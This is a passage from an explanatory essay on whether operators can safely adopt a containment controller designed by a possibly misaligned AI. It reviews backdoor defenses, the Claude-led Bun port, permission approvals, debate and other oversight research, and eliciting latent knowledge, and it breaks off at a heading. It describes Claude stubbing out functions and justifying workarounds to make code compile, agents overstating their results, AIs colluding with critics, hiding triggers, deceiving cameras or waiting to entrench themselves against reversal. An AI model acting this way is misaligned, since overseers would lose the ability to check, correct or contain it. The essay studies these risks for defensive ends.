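People can sometimes remove a flaw that they cannot detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody has seen and does no harm if there are none.

One of their methods works for quantities that follow a straight line. Suppose the right answer for an input x is always 2x + 1, and an outside company supplies a model that is correct for nearly every x but has a planted flaw that makes it answer −1,000 when x is 10. A user who needs the answer for 10 doesn't ask for it directly:

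1. The user picks two other inputs at random, say 2 and 6.
2. The model answers 5 and 13.
3. The straight line through those two points gives 21 at x = 10, which is correct.
4. The user repeats this with other random pairs and takes the median, so that an occasional bad answer has no effect.

If the flaw affects 1 percent of inputs, a random pair will include an affected input at most about 2 percent of the time. The designer could defeat the method by corrupting a large share of the inputs, but ordinary random tests would then show that the model is inaccurate. Testing is a good way to establish that a model is right on average, and here that is enough to protect every input.

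To use the method, the user must know from a source other than the designer that the true answers lie close to a straight line, or follow one of a few other simple patterns for which Goldwasser and colleagues proved similar results. For a problem that only the AI understands, people may not know what pattern the right answers follow. Small errors also grow when the user extends the line, and with the basic method this growth is roughly proportional to the number of input variables.

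The operators cannot work out whether to block one message by averaging the verdicts on two others, because a controller's decisions do not lie on a line. They could still borrow the idea by placing a simple device of their own in front of the controller to rewrite each message in a standard form, fill the unused bits with random values and vary the timing slightly. This would scramble a trigger hidden in the spare bits or the timing, even if the operators did not know it existed. A trigger hidden in the content of a message would still get through, because the device has to deliver the content intact.

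A requesting system that knew about the device would presumably choose the second kind of trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) found the same problem with adding random noise to a model's inputs, because a designer who knows what noise to expect can plant a flaw that survives it. The operators would do better to choose the device after the system has submitted its design, and to keep the device's details from the system.

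## Changes adopted faster than anyone could read them

Adrian Thompson could study one circuit of 32 cells for as long as he liked. People who adopt AI-written software often have far too much of it to read, even though they could understand any single page. In May 2026, the engineer Jarred Sumner supervised Anthropic's Claude as it translated a program of 535,496 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days.

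The program, Bun, runs JavaScript code outside web browsers, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, explains that Bun kept crashing and leaking memory, partly because its original language, Zig, leaves programmers to release memory themselves. Rust automates much of this, and its compiler rejects many memory mistakes. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the translation.

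Anthropic had bought Bun five months earlier. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting Claude write and run software, is built on Bun, so Claude was rewriting software that the permission checks on its own actions depend on.

### How long a reading would take

SmartBear, which sells code-review tools, analyzed reviews at Cisco and concluded in an article on CM Crossroads that people should review no more than about 400 to 500 lines an hour, and that those going faster than 1,000 probably aren't looking at the code at all. Conley, a software developer, quotes another result from the study, that reviewers going faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87 percent of cases.

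At 400 lines an hour, reading the old program once would take about 1,340 hours, or 167 eight-hour days. The port added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 315 days. Both figures are optimistic, because SmartBear also advised reviewers to stop after an hour. A close translation is probably quicker to check than new code, though, since the reviewer can compare it with the original. But at its peak Claude was writing about 1,300 lines a minute, so a careful reader would have needed more than three hours for each minute of output.

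### What Sumner relied on

Sumner relied most heavily on Bun's existing tests. They were written in a language that did not depend on Zig or Rust, so both versions could run them. On one Linux system they made about 1.39 million separate checks. The work went as follows:

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude planning how to express Zig patterns in Rust. Claude wrote the plan up as a guide, which Sumner read.
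2. Claude translated three of the 1,448 files as a trial.
3. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation and two others looked for faults in it.
4. As many as 64 copies at a time worked through some 16,000 compiler errors.
5. Claude fixed failing tests until every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

Before merging the port into Bun's main code, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running and read a lot of the new code beside the old. The translation was close enough to the original that anyone who knew the Zig version could understand any part of the Rust one, so spot checks were informative.

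The reviewing copies saw only the proposed change, not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. They caught some serious faults in code that compiled and looked plausible, including one that would have made Bun release memory another component was still using. But they were copies of the same model, so the same misunderstanding could affect all three.

When a mistake kept recurring, Sumner changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, when asked to get the code to compile, Claude had replaced some troublesome functions with empty stand-ins and written long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. The data center's operators might consider a similar rule for their forty pages.

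### What the tests missed

The port introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and no longer did. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked a condition also added a file to a list. Zig runs such a line in every version of the program, but Rust's compiler removes that kind of check, and anything inside it, from the version that users install. As a result, the feature worked in the developers' debug version and broke in the released one. A misaligned author could exploit this difference, and tests of the debug version alone would not reveal it.

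In another case, Claude had left a temporary value of 64 where the old program used 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could track from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asked why tests that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed Rust. Andrew Kelley created Zig, so he has a stake in the comparison, just as Sumner's employer has a stake in selling Claude. "Unreviewed" is too strong, since Sumner read part of the code. But Kelley is right that the tests could not show that the program was free of bugs. They could detect departures from the old behavior fairly well, which is what matters most in a port, but only in cases that somebody had thought to test. An equivalence proof for a circuit covers every input. Old faults could also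 survive the port, and Claude copied at least one counting error from Zig into Rust.

A blog post by wiggels reports that, a day after the merge, somebody filed a complaint that the code failed even basic checks by Miri, a tool that looks for memory errors in Rust. *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (kt3k, 2026) reports that the developers patched 36 reachable security issues in the week of the merge, though some may predate the port. Sumner's team later completed 11 rounds of AI security review and began testing Bun's parsers around the clock with automatically generated inputs.

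The team first offered the port as a preview version, and Claude Code switched to it on June 17. Willison (2026) found the unreleased Bun's version number in an installed copy of Claude Code. Prisma, which runs other companies' applications, tested the port against failures it had suffered with the old version, and adopted the port because it did better. Prisma added that people still needed to review the translated code. The first stable release came on August 20, three months after the merge (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*).

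The port seems to have been a good decision overall. Sumner counted 128 old bugs fixed by the port and the work that followed, and in one test of 2,000 repeated builds, memory use fell from 6,745 megabytes to 609. But the notes for the next release, *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026), list at least seven regressions from version 1.4.0, without attributing them to the port. One regression ended some network requests too early. A day later, *Bun v1.4.2* (dylan, 2026) announced a fix for a fault that 1.4.1 had introduced.

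After the port, automated proposals kept accumulating. Open pull requests (proposed changes awaiting a decision) from Bun's automated account rose from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days, or about 67 a day, according to *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026). By mid-August the project had more than 5,000 open requests from all sources, according to *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen), which quotes Sumner as saying that most now came from "Claude prompting Claude". Many may be duplicates or not worth adopting, but a person or an AI still has to decide which.

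In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely thinks other teams could do a similarly fast rewrite if they had a motivated engineer who knew the code well, an extremely robust set of tests and plenty of money for the AI. The operators have engineers who know the old controller, but they have no tests for whether containment still holds, and the change they are considering is not a translation of existing code, as Bun's was.

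### Approving without looking

An alternative to reviewing everything afterward is to have the AI ask before each risky step. Claude Code traditionally asked before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93 percent of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure was 97 percent by August 2026.

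If only 1 request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99 percent, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test whether people read the requests, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent among people who had already answered 50 or more requests.

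An automatic classifier, a model that judges each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. People caught 6 of the 116 that it missed, so using both would have raised the total only to 943. People caught a smaller share of the commands the classifier missed than of the rest, so the two did not fail independently.

These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and it was using them to argue for replacing manual approval with the classifier. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having agreed to it.

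People are more critical when the question is less routine. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3 percent of permission requests. The operators should therefore review a containment change separately from everyday approvals. They could also have at least one engineer assess the controller's design without having read the forty pages. The classifier is similarly shown the user's instructions and Claude's commands but not Claude's explanations, so that Claude cannot talk it into a bad decision.

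Even experts who give a case their full attention can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

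Training people to use AI does not necessarily prevent this. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave advice from a language model to 44 physicians who had taken a course on AI. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases scored about 73 percent on diagnosis, while those with error-free advice scored about 85 percent. Unlike the engineers with the controller, all these doctors could have worked out the answer from the case in front of them.

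### From advice to control in Google's data centers

Google gave an AI control of physical equipment much more gradually. Cooling a data center means adjusting pumps, chillers and cooling towers that affect one another, and the best settings depend on the weather and the computers' workload. In 2016, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced a system that recommended settings. The system used neural networks trained on past sensor readings to predict energy use, and other networks to predict temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not push the plant past its limits. In a live test, it cut the energy used for cooling by 40 percent.

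Human operators examined the recommendations and carried them out. They learned some new practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but told DeepMind that following the advice took too much effort and supervision. In 2018, DeepMind announced that the AI now controlled the cooling directly in several data centers:

1. Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors.
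2. Its neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use.
3. It discards any action it is not confident about, and any that would break safety limits set by the operators.
4. It sends the best remaining action to the data center.
5. The local control system checks the action against its own limits before carrying it out.

The operators could leave AI control at any time, and the plant would return to its ordinary rules. DeepMind also gave up some savings for safety by limiting the AI to a narrower range of settings than it might have used. Savings still grew from about 12 percent at the start to about 30 percent after some months, as the system gathered more data.

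The approach has since spread to other buildings. In 2022, Jerry Luo and colleagues reported that a similar controller cut energy use by about 9 and 13 percent at two commercial sites. Jim Gao, who had worked on Google's system, co-founded Phaidra, which sells AI control of industrial cooling.

The people supervising the cooling did not need to understand each decision, because they knew which temperatures and pressures were safe and had equipment that enforced those limits. The two years of advice were a useful trial because a poor recommendation would usually have shown up in the temperature or the energy bill. A trial of the network controller would be less informative, because a misaligned system could behave well until it had more control.

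### What people can undo

The harm H from a bad change depends heavily on how long it stays in place, so people don't need to be as sure that a change is good if they can quickly reverse it. A bad cooling setting lasts until the next one replaces it or an operator switches the AI off, and Bun's users could reinstall the old version.

Suppose a good change brings a total benefit, B, of 1, and a bad one does 1 unit of harm a day, so its total harm, H, is the number of days it stays in use. By the earlier formula, the change is worth adopting only if the probability that it is bad is below B/(B + H). The fault that cut Bun's network requests short lasted 15 days in the stable version. With H at 15, the limit is 1/16, or about 6 percent. If the fault is in a chip and people need nine months to replace it, the design time OpenAI reported for Jalapeño, H is about 270 and the limit falls to 0.4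 percent. If nobody can ever remove the bad change, H keeps growing and may have no useful upper bound.

Engineers can't patch a finished chip's circuits the way they patch a program, although software can sometimes work around a fault. They can put the old chip back if they have kept it in working order, but this tends to get harder with time. Bun's developers, for example, have added many features and fixes since the port, so returning to Zig would now mean losing or rewriting them. An AI system trying to keep its controller in place could wait until the operators had scrapped the old controller and come to depend on the new one.

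The operators could instead test the design on a reprogrammable chip, like the one Thompson used, and reload the old design if something went wrong. But then anyone who could reach the programming connection could change the controller, so the operators would have to keep that connection physically out of the system's reach.

Reversing a change also does not undo its effects. Anthropic's scale for the severity of an AI agent's actions runs from 0, for fully reversible actions such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. A leak may take only one command, and restoring the old controller would not reverse it.

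The operators could keep the old controller and install the new one in series with it, so that a message leaves only if both allow it. The old controller would still carry the halt command. A bad design for the new controller could then block too many messages, but it could not by itself open that route to the internet. This setup would not fix a leak in the old controller's hardware, such as information escaping through its power use.

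Google's operators never had to consider a change that would remove their ability to reverse it. The cooling AI could choose settings, but it could not alter the local control system that checked them or the switch that returned the plant to its ordinary rules. The network controller does both of those jobs for the AI that has asked to replace it.

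## Weaker judges and stronger advisers: the oversight experiments

Google's operators could see the result of each cooling setting, but the data center's operators have to judge the new controller before they install it, and the system that designed it knows more about the subject than they do. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let overseers judge the work of systems more capable than themselves. How well these methods can work depends partly on whether checking work is easier than producing it, and researchers disagree about that.

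### Whether checking is easier than producing

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that if an AI's plan were powerful enough to secure the world against other dangerous AIs, people could not check it before carrying it out. He reasoned that a plan people could not have made themselves must draw on facts they don't know, so they can't foresee everything it will do. Yudkowsky compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics they had not discovered.

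Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that this was probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because checking is much easier than producing in almost every field of research and development. Wei gives everyday examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Engineers may need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, while anyone can quickly see whether it works. But ordinary use only shows visitors things like whether the photos load, and doesn't show whether someone could steal their passwords.

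The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that people get the intuition that checking is easier than generating from problems that happen to be easy to check. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives a counterexample. Anyone can write a program that halts, but because of the halting problem, no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it halts. A commenter replied that overseers don't need such a procedure, because they can reject a program that is hard to judge and ask for one that obviously halts.

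Another commenter suggested numbers that are the product of two primes. Making one takes a single multiplication, while checking a very large one seems to require finding its factors, which is extremely slow. But whoever made the number knows its factors and can supply them. Given 103 and 149 as the factors of 15,347, the checker only has to multiply them and confirm that both are prime, which is quick even for enormous numbers. A producer often has information that would make the work easy to check, and a checker can refuse work that comes without it.

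The system's request makes two claims, the first of which fits Christiano's view and the second Wentworth's. The first is that the present controller leaks, which the engineers can confirm by trying a sequence of messages that the system supplies. The second is that the new controller has no such leak. This claim covers every possible sequence, so no single example can establish it. Yudkowsky's argument is about far more powerful plans than this, but the design could still depend on effects that the engineers don't know about, just as Thompson's evolved circuit depended on its unconnected cells.

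### What a critic's silence is worth

A second AI system, acting as a critic, could help people check the claim that the new controller is safe. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike explains that people find it much easier to confirm a bug that a model has pointed out than to find it themselves. A commenter on Wentworth's post looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking programs with hidden malicious behavior, and thought that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

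If the critic finds a real flaw, the operators can reject the design or ask for a repair. Another commenter asked what happens when the critic finds nothing, since a tool for finding problems never establishes that none are left. Its silence is still some evidence. Suppose the engineers think there is a 10 percent chance that the controller has a dangerous flaw, and that the critic finds 80 percent of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. If it reports nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to

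0.1 × 0.2 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 0.022, or about 2 percent.

That would be good enough for most software. But if the harm at stake is a thousand times the benefit, the operators need to get the chance of a flaw below about 0.1 percent. To get there from 10 percent, the critic would have to catch about 99.1 percent of flaws.

The engineers could estimate the critic's catch rate by planting flaws in other designs. However, they can plant only flaws they know how to make, and a misaligned critic could report those but not a real one. Yudkowsky expects very capable systems to cooperate in this way. A designer could promise its checker a share of whatever it gained, and he thinks that a group of sufficiently intelligent systems "can probably behave as a single agent". The checker would have to verify that the designer will keep its promise, which Yudkowsky thinks systems of about human intelligence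 cannot do.

### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two systems to oppose each other:

1. A person asks both systems a question.
2. Each system gives an answer.
3. The systems take turns making short statements, in which they defend their own answers and expose flaws in the other's.
4. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
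5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training adjusts both systems to win more often.

Suppose the operators ask whether the new controller could ever let data out. The critic says it will whenever a certain counter reaches its maximum. The designer replies that another circuit resets the counter long before then. The critic answers that the reset doesn't work while the halt command is on. An engineer can now settle the dispute by looking up one connection in the design, without judging the other thirty-nine pages.

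The proposal depends on the claim that, in such a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". It also requires the judge to hear the whole debate before deciding. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one system recommends Alaska for a vacation and the other recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. The first says the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after any of the first three statements might pick the wrong destination.

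A debate can be short even if the full argument is enormous. Suppose a system claims that there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are really 168. Its opponent asks how many are below 500. The system truthfully answers 95, which commits it to 74 in the upper half, where there are only 73. The opponent picks the upper half and asks the system to split it again. After about ten splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime without counting all the primes. For a trillion numbers, they would need only about 40 splits.

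Irving and colleagues generalized this with complexity theory, which classifies questions by the time and memory needed to answer them. They limited the judge to polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The judge alone can answer the questions in a class called P. With an adviser who supplies an answer to check, the judge can answer those in NP, which includes large Sudokus. With two debaters who play perfectly and may take a polynomial number of turns, the judge can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

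The proof uses the structure of a debate. A system has a winning first statement if, for every reply, it has a second statement that wins against every further reply, and so on until the judge can check the result. Complexity theorists already knew that every PSPACE question can take this form.

Irving and colleagues presented the theorem as an analogy, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes. They also ran a small experiment in which the judge, a program, had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. When two agents competed to convince the judge by choosing which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

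The agents in that experiment could not lie about a pixel, and debate needs evidence of this kind. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is not useful if the judge never sees the coin. The controller's designer and critic could both point to parts of the design file, but the engineers would need to measure the finished chip themselves to settle a dispute about how it behaves. The designer and critic might also have aims outside the debate that they could serve better by cooperating than by winning.

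### Errors that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tried debate with people as debaters and judges, using physics questions. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, such as using an ambiguous word and later choosing whichever meaning was more convenient. The researchers changed the rules to stop most of these tactics. For debates between AI systems, they proposed saving a copy of a system when it makes a statement. The opponent can question the copy later, and the copy won't know which part of the argument is in dispute. The operators could use this rule even without a debate, by asking separate copies of the system what the forty pages mean by "isolated".

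The researchers found no rule to stop what they call obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments with a fatal error that neither debater can locate. They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Quick tests show that the number is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can pick some number X and argue as follows:

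1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. It has no prime factor larger than X, other than itself.
3. Therefore it is prime.

The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't say which step is wrong. If the honest debater could always identify the wrong step, the two debaters could keep narrowing the range until they had factored the number.

The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the error is either. Barnes and Christiano describe how to make such arguments. The debater picks many claims, each of which is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about 1 in 1,000. A debater defending a wrong answer has therefore almost certainly assumed something false, which makes the answer much easier to defend.

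Such an argument is hard to tell from an honest one, because a long honest argument can also fail if one step is wrong. Suppose the forty pages contain 1,000 steps and one is false. An engineer who checks 20 steps at random has a 2 percent chance of finding it, and would need to check 950 to have a 95 percent chance. Sumner's spot checks of the Bun port were more informative because the same few patterns recurred throughout the code, while an obfuscated argument may contain only one error.

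This problem also affects honest systems. Barnes and Christiano think experts can often be justifiably 90 percent confident of an answer without being able to write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step. A well-meaning system might know from long experience with circuits that its controller was safe and still lose a debate about it.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debate rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power can always win, even against a dishonest one with vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For the controller, this could mean documenting how and why every part works in every situation, so the debate would no longer let people avoid the long argument.

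### Doubting an argument without finding its flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to short debates but gave the opponent a different task. The opponent, called the estimator, no longer has to find the error:

1. A system called the prover answers the question and breaks its argument into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each claim is true.
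3. The prover picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. The prover breaks that claim into smaller ones, and they continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge.
5. In each round, the prover gains in proportion to any error it has correctly identified, and the estimator loses the same amount.

Suppose the prover makes four claims, one of which is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 75 percent chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover challenges is probably true, so the estimate is off by only a quarter. If the prover hides the error among four more claims in the next round, the estimate is off by about a sixteenth. So the prover gains very little from the confusion, and the estimator can keep doubting the conclusion.

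Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can limit any prover's gains in this way without much more computing power. But their bound on the estimator's work grows at least eightfold with each claim added to a round, so the prover has to split its argument into only a few claims at a time.

An estimator could also defeat a true argument by casting a little doubt on every part of it. The method therefore guarantees success to an honest prover only if the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. For example, if two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority. An ε of 1/4 is then just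 enough to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 4.

Arguments for containment tend to be much less stable. If the controller is safe only when all 50 routes out are closed, a 2 percent doubt about each route could add up to certainty that one is open, so ρ is 50. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d + 1), where d is the number of rounds after the opening claim. With two such rounds, the reward is 1/64 for the drug studies and 1/125,000 for the controller, which is so small that training can hardly reward honesty.

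Separate barriers make the argument more stable. Suppose data can escape only if three barriers all fail, and each has at most a 2 percent chance of failing. The chance of escape is then at most 2 percent, even if the barriers always fail together, so ρ is 1. By this measure, the dissimilar barriers that Babcock and colleagues recommended would also make the case for containment easier for a weaker judge to check. The operators could ask the system for a design whose safety does not depend on every part of the forty pages being right.

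If an honest prover can't find a stable argument, the method rejects its claim. This is cautious, but it would leave the operators with the leak. An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error.

### Oversight across a gap in ability

These theorems say little about how well real systems will do. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a more capable system. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which chess players use. If one player has a rating that is g points lower than the other's, the weaker player's expected score is

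1 ÷ (1 + 10^(g/400)).

Equal players each score 50 percent. A player 200 points behind scores about 24 percent, and one 400 points behind scores 1/11, or about 9 percent.

For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then had language models play four games, in which an overseer tried to stop or expose an opponent. Each model got one rating for its skill as an overseer and another for its skill in evading oversight. The researchers fitted lines to show how these skills rose with general ability, and used the lines to estimate success at a gap of 400 points:

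| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after two debaters have argued for three rounds | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector looks for a hidden fault in a program that passes its tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to keep an AI from escaping in a simulation of an AI company | 9.4% |

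The figure for debate, 51.7 percent, is the highest of the four, but it is barely above the 50 percent a judge would get by tossing a coin. Random play almost never wins the other games. All four figures are extrapolations, because the highest-rated model was only 274 points above the lowest.

The figures also assume that overseers may work in a chain, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The chain succeeds only if every step does. In a game that favors neither side, a single step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9 percent of the time. Splitting the gap into two equal steps gives each a 24 percent chance of success, so both succeed only about 6 percent of the time. Suppose instead that overseers play against models of equal general ability as if they were 400 points ahead. By the researchers' formula, covering the same gap in one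 step then succeeds 50 percent of the time, in two steps 58 percent and in three steps 56 percent. A chain is useful only where overseeing is easier than evading for models of equal ability, and even then too many steps lower the success rate.

Backdoor Code is the experiment closest to the operators' fear of a hidden trigger. A model altered a program so that it still passed its original tests but gave a wrong answer on one input the model had chosen. The inspector read the code without its comments and judged it five times, with the majority verdict counting. More capable models made more backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect. This is mildly encouraging, but the backdoors were simple, and people would often have found them obvious. The models date from early 2025 or before, and they cheated because the researchers told them to. Current models can probably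 hide a fault much better, though they are also better inspectors.

The operators will also have to judge more than one request. Engels and colleagues propose measuring a "control half-life", the time after which overseers have an even chance of having lost control. If the operators stop 99 percent of harmful requests, they reach that point after 69 harmful requests.

### Judges who could not read the story

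Experiments designed to test debate have given better results. In a common version, a judge answers a question about a short story that only the debaters can read, though they may quote from it. In a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues, both the debaters and the judges were people. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after hearing a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in 2024. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help, and model judges were right 76 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent without help.

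*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges also did better when the debaters had trained by debating copies of themselves. It discusses why Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when an earlier study had not. They pointed to their longer debates, to judges who could ask questions, and to a larger gap between judges and debaters. Judges in the earlier study could read the story for a limited time. If this explanation is right, the engineers should be able to question both systems for as long as they like, rather than read a finished transcript.

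However, the judges in these experiments lacked only information. Any of them could have answered the question by reading the story, and a sentence quoted from it often settled a dispute. The engineers already have the whole design and still can't follow it, so a quoted part of the circuit helps them only if they understand what that part does. In the Debate game, Engels and colleagues found that more capable debaters were no better at persuading the judge, while more capable judges were right more often. So the operators may gain more from a better judge than from better debaters.

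### When AI does the safety research

The controller is a single safety measure, but AI systems have begun to produce safety research more generally. Christiano expects them to greatly speed up alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous. Wentworth disagrees because the research is hard to check. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) argues that most products in an ordinary house are worse than they need to be in ways their owner never notices, so the makers have little reason to improve them. Wentworth expects alignment work by AI to have similar hidden faults, because the people who commission it won't know what to look for. A commenter replied that a close look at popular products more often reveals clever ideas that the buyer had missed. People can also live with a mediocre refrigerator, so delegation works well enough in most of life, but it may not in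 containment.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* announced an experiment in which AI did well at such work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The researchers scored each method by the fraction of the performance gap between the two models that it closed. For example, if the weak teacher gets 60 percent of answers right and the strong student could reach 80 percent with perfect supervision, a student that reaches 70 percent scores 0.5.

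According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, two human researchers scored 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and scored 0.97. Each copy started with a deliberately vague direction, and the copies shared their findings in a forum. In the example, the humans' student would get about 65 percent of answers right and Claude's about 79 percent. But the headline adds that the results "vanished in production".

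The agents could send each idea to a server that scored it, so they could make rapid progress without anyone judging their reasoning. This is close to how AlphaEvolve works, and it has the same weakness. A method can work under the conditions in which the agents developed it and fail elsewhere. Anthropic discovered the failure by trying the method in a different setting, which people can do without understanding why the method worked.

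Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (August 2026) had agents search for training methods that correct ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception. The agents' methods improved scores on safety tests while preserving the models' capabilities. The best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and did better than ideas from experienced researchers. Anthropic cautions that its evaluations are only proxies for misalignment in real use, and that it did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training. A method that taught a model to recognize the evaluations could also earn a high score.

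An agent's own account of its work may be less reliable than a score. Suppose an agent tries to invent a training method as good as one people have already found, and its write-up describes a success even though the method achieves only a small part of the human method's gain. Anyone who measures the gain will notice the shortfall, but someone who reads only the write-up will overrate the method.

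Such an agent may exaggerate its results without meaning to deceive anyone, as people do. So the operators can't assume a system's justification is accurate, even if they have no reason to suspect its motives. They could treat the forty pages as a list of claims to test, and decide what results they would accept before reading the system's account of its own tests. Their own staff could run the tests, in conditions the system had not used during its work. If they wanted a summary of the results, someone other than the designer could write it from the original records.

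In its experiments, Anthropic could compare an agent's claims with a score. The operators could get a score for the leak by measuring how much data escapes through the old controller and the new one. They have no comparable score for whether the new controller opens another way out, and the forty pages may be their only evidence on that point.

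## The guarded vault: finding out what a system knows and intends

Even the score for the leak depends on the instrument that measures it. If the engineers take the figure from the controller's own traffic counter, a new controller will bring the reading down to zero whether it stops the leak or only stops counting. The system that designed the controller may well know which it has built, and the engineers could ask it if they had a way to get a truthful answer.

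Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, look for a way to train a system to tell people what it knows about things they cannot see. Their thought experiment is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI runs the vault's machinery in combinations too complicated for the owner to follow, and the owner sees only a camera image of the room. The AI chooses its actions as follows:

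1. A component called the predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions.
2. It predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out that sequence.
3. Another model, which has learned to imitate human judgments, rates how good the predicted video looks.
4. The AI repeats this for many sequences and carries out the one with the best rating.

Some action sequences stop a thief, while others let the thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake or make the camera keep showing the diamond after it is gone. If the predicted videos look the same, they get the same ratings. The AI could deceive its owner this way without intending to, because the search picks the sequence whose predicted video looks best.

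Christiano and colleagues think it would be sensible for the owner to add more cameras, but they don't want to depend on this. A capable enough system might fool all the cameras at once, and the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it. They would rather use information the predictor already has. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has taken it, the predictor must somehow represent the theft.

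### Two reporters that pass the same training

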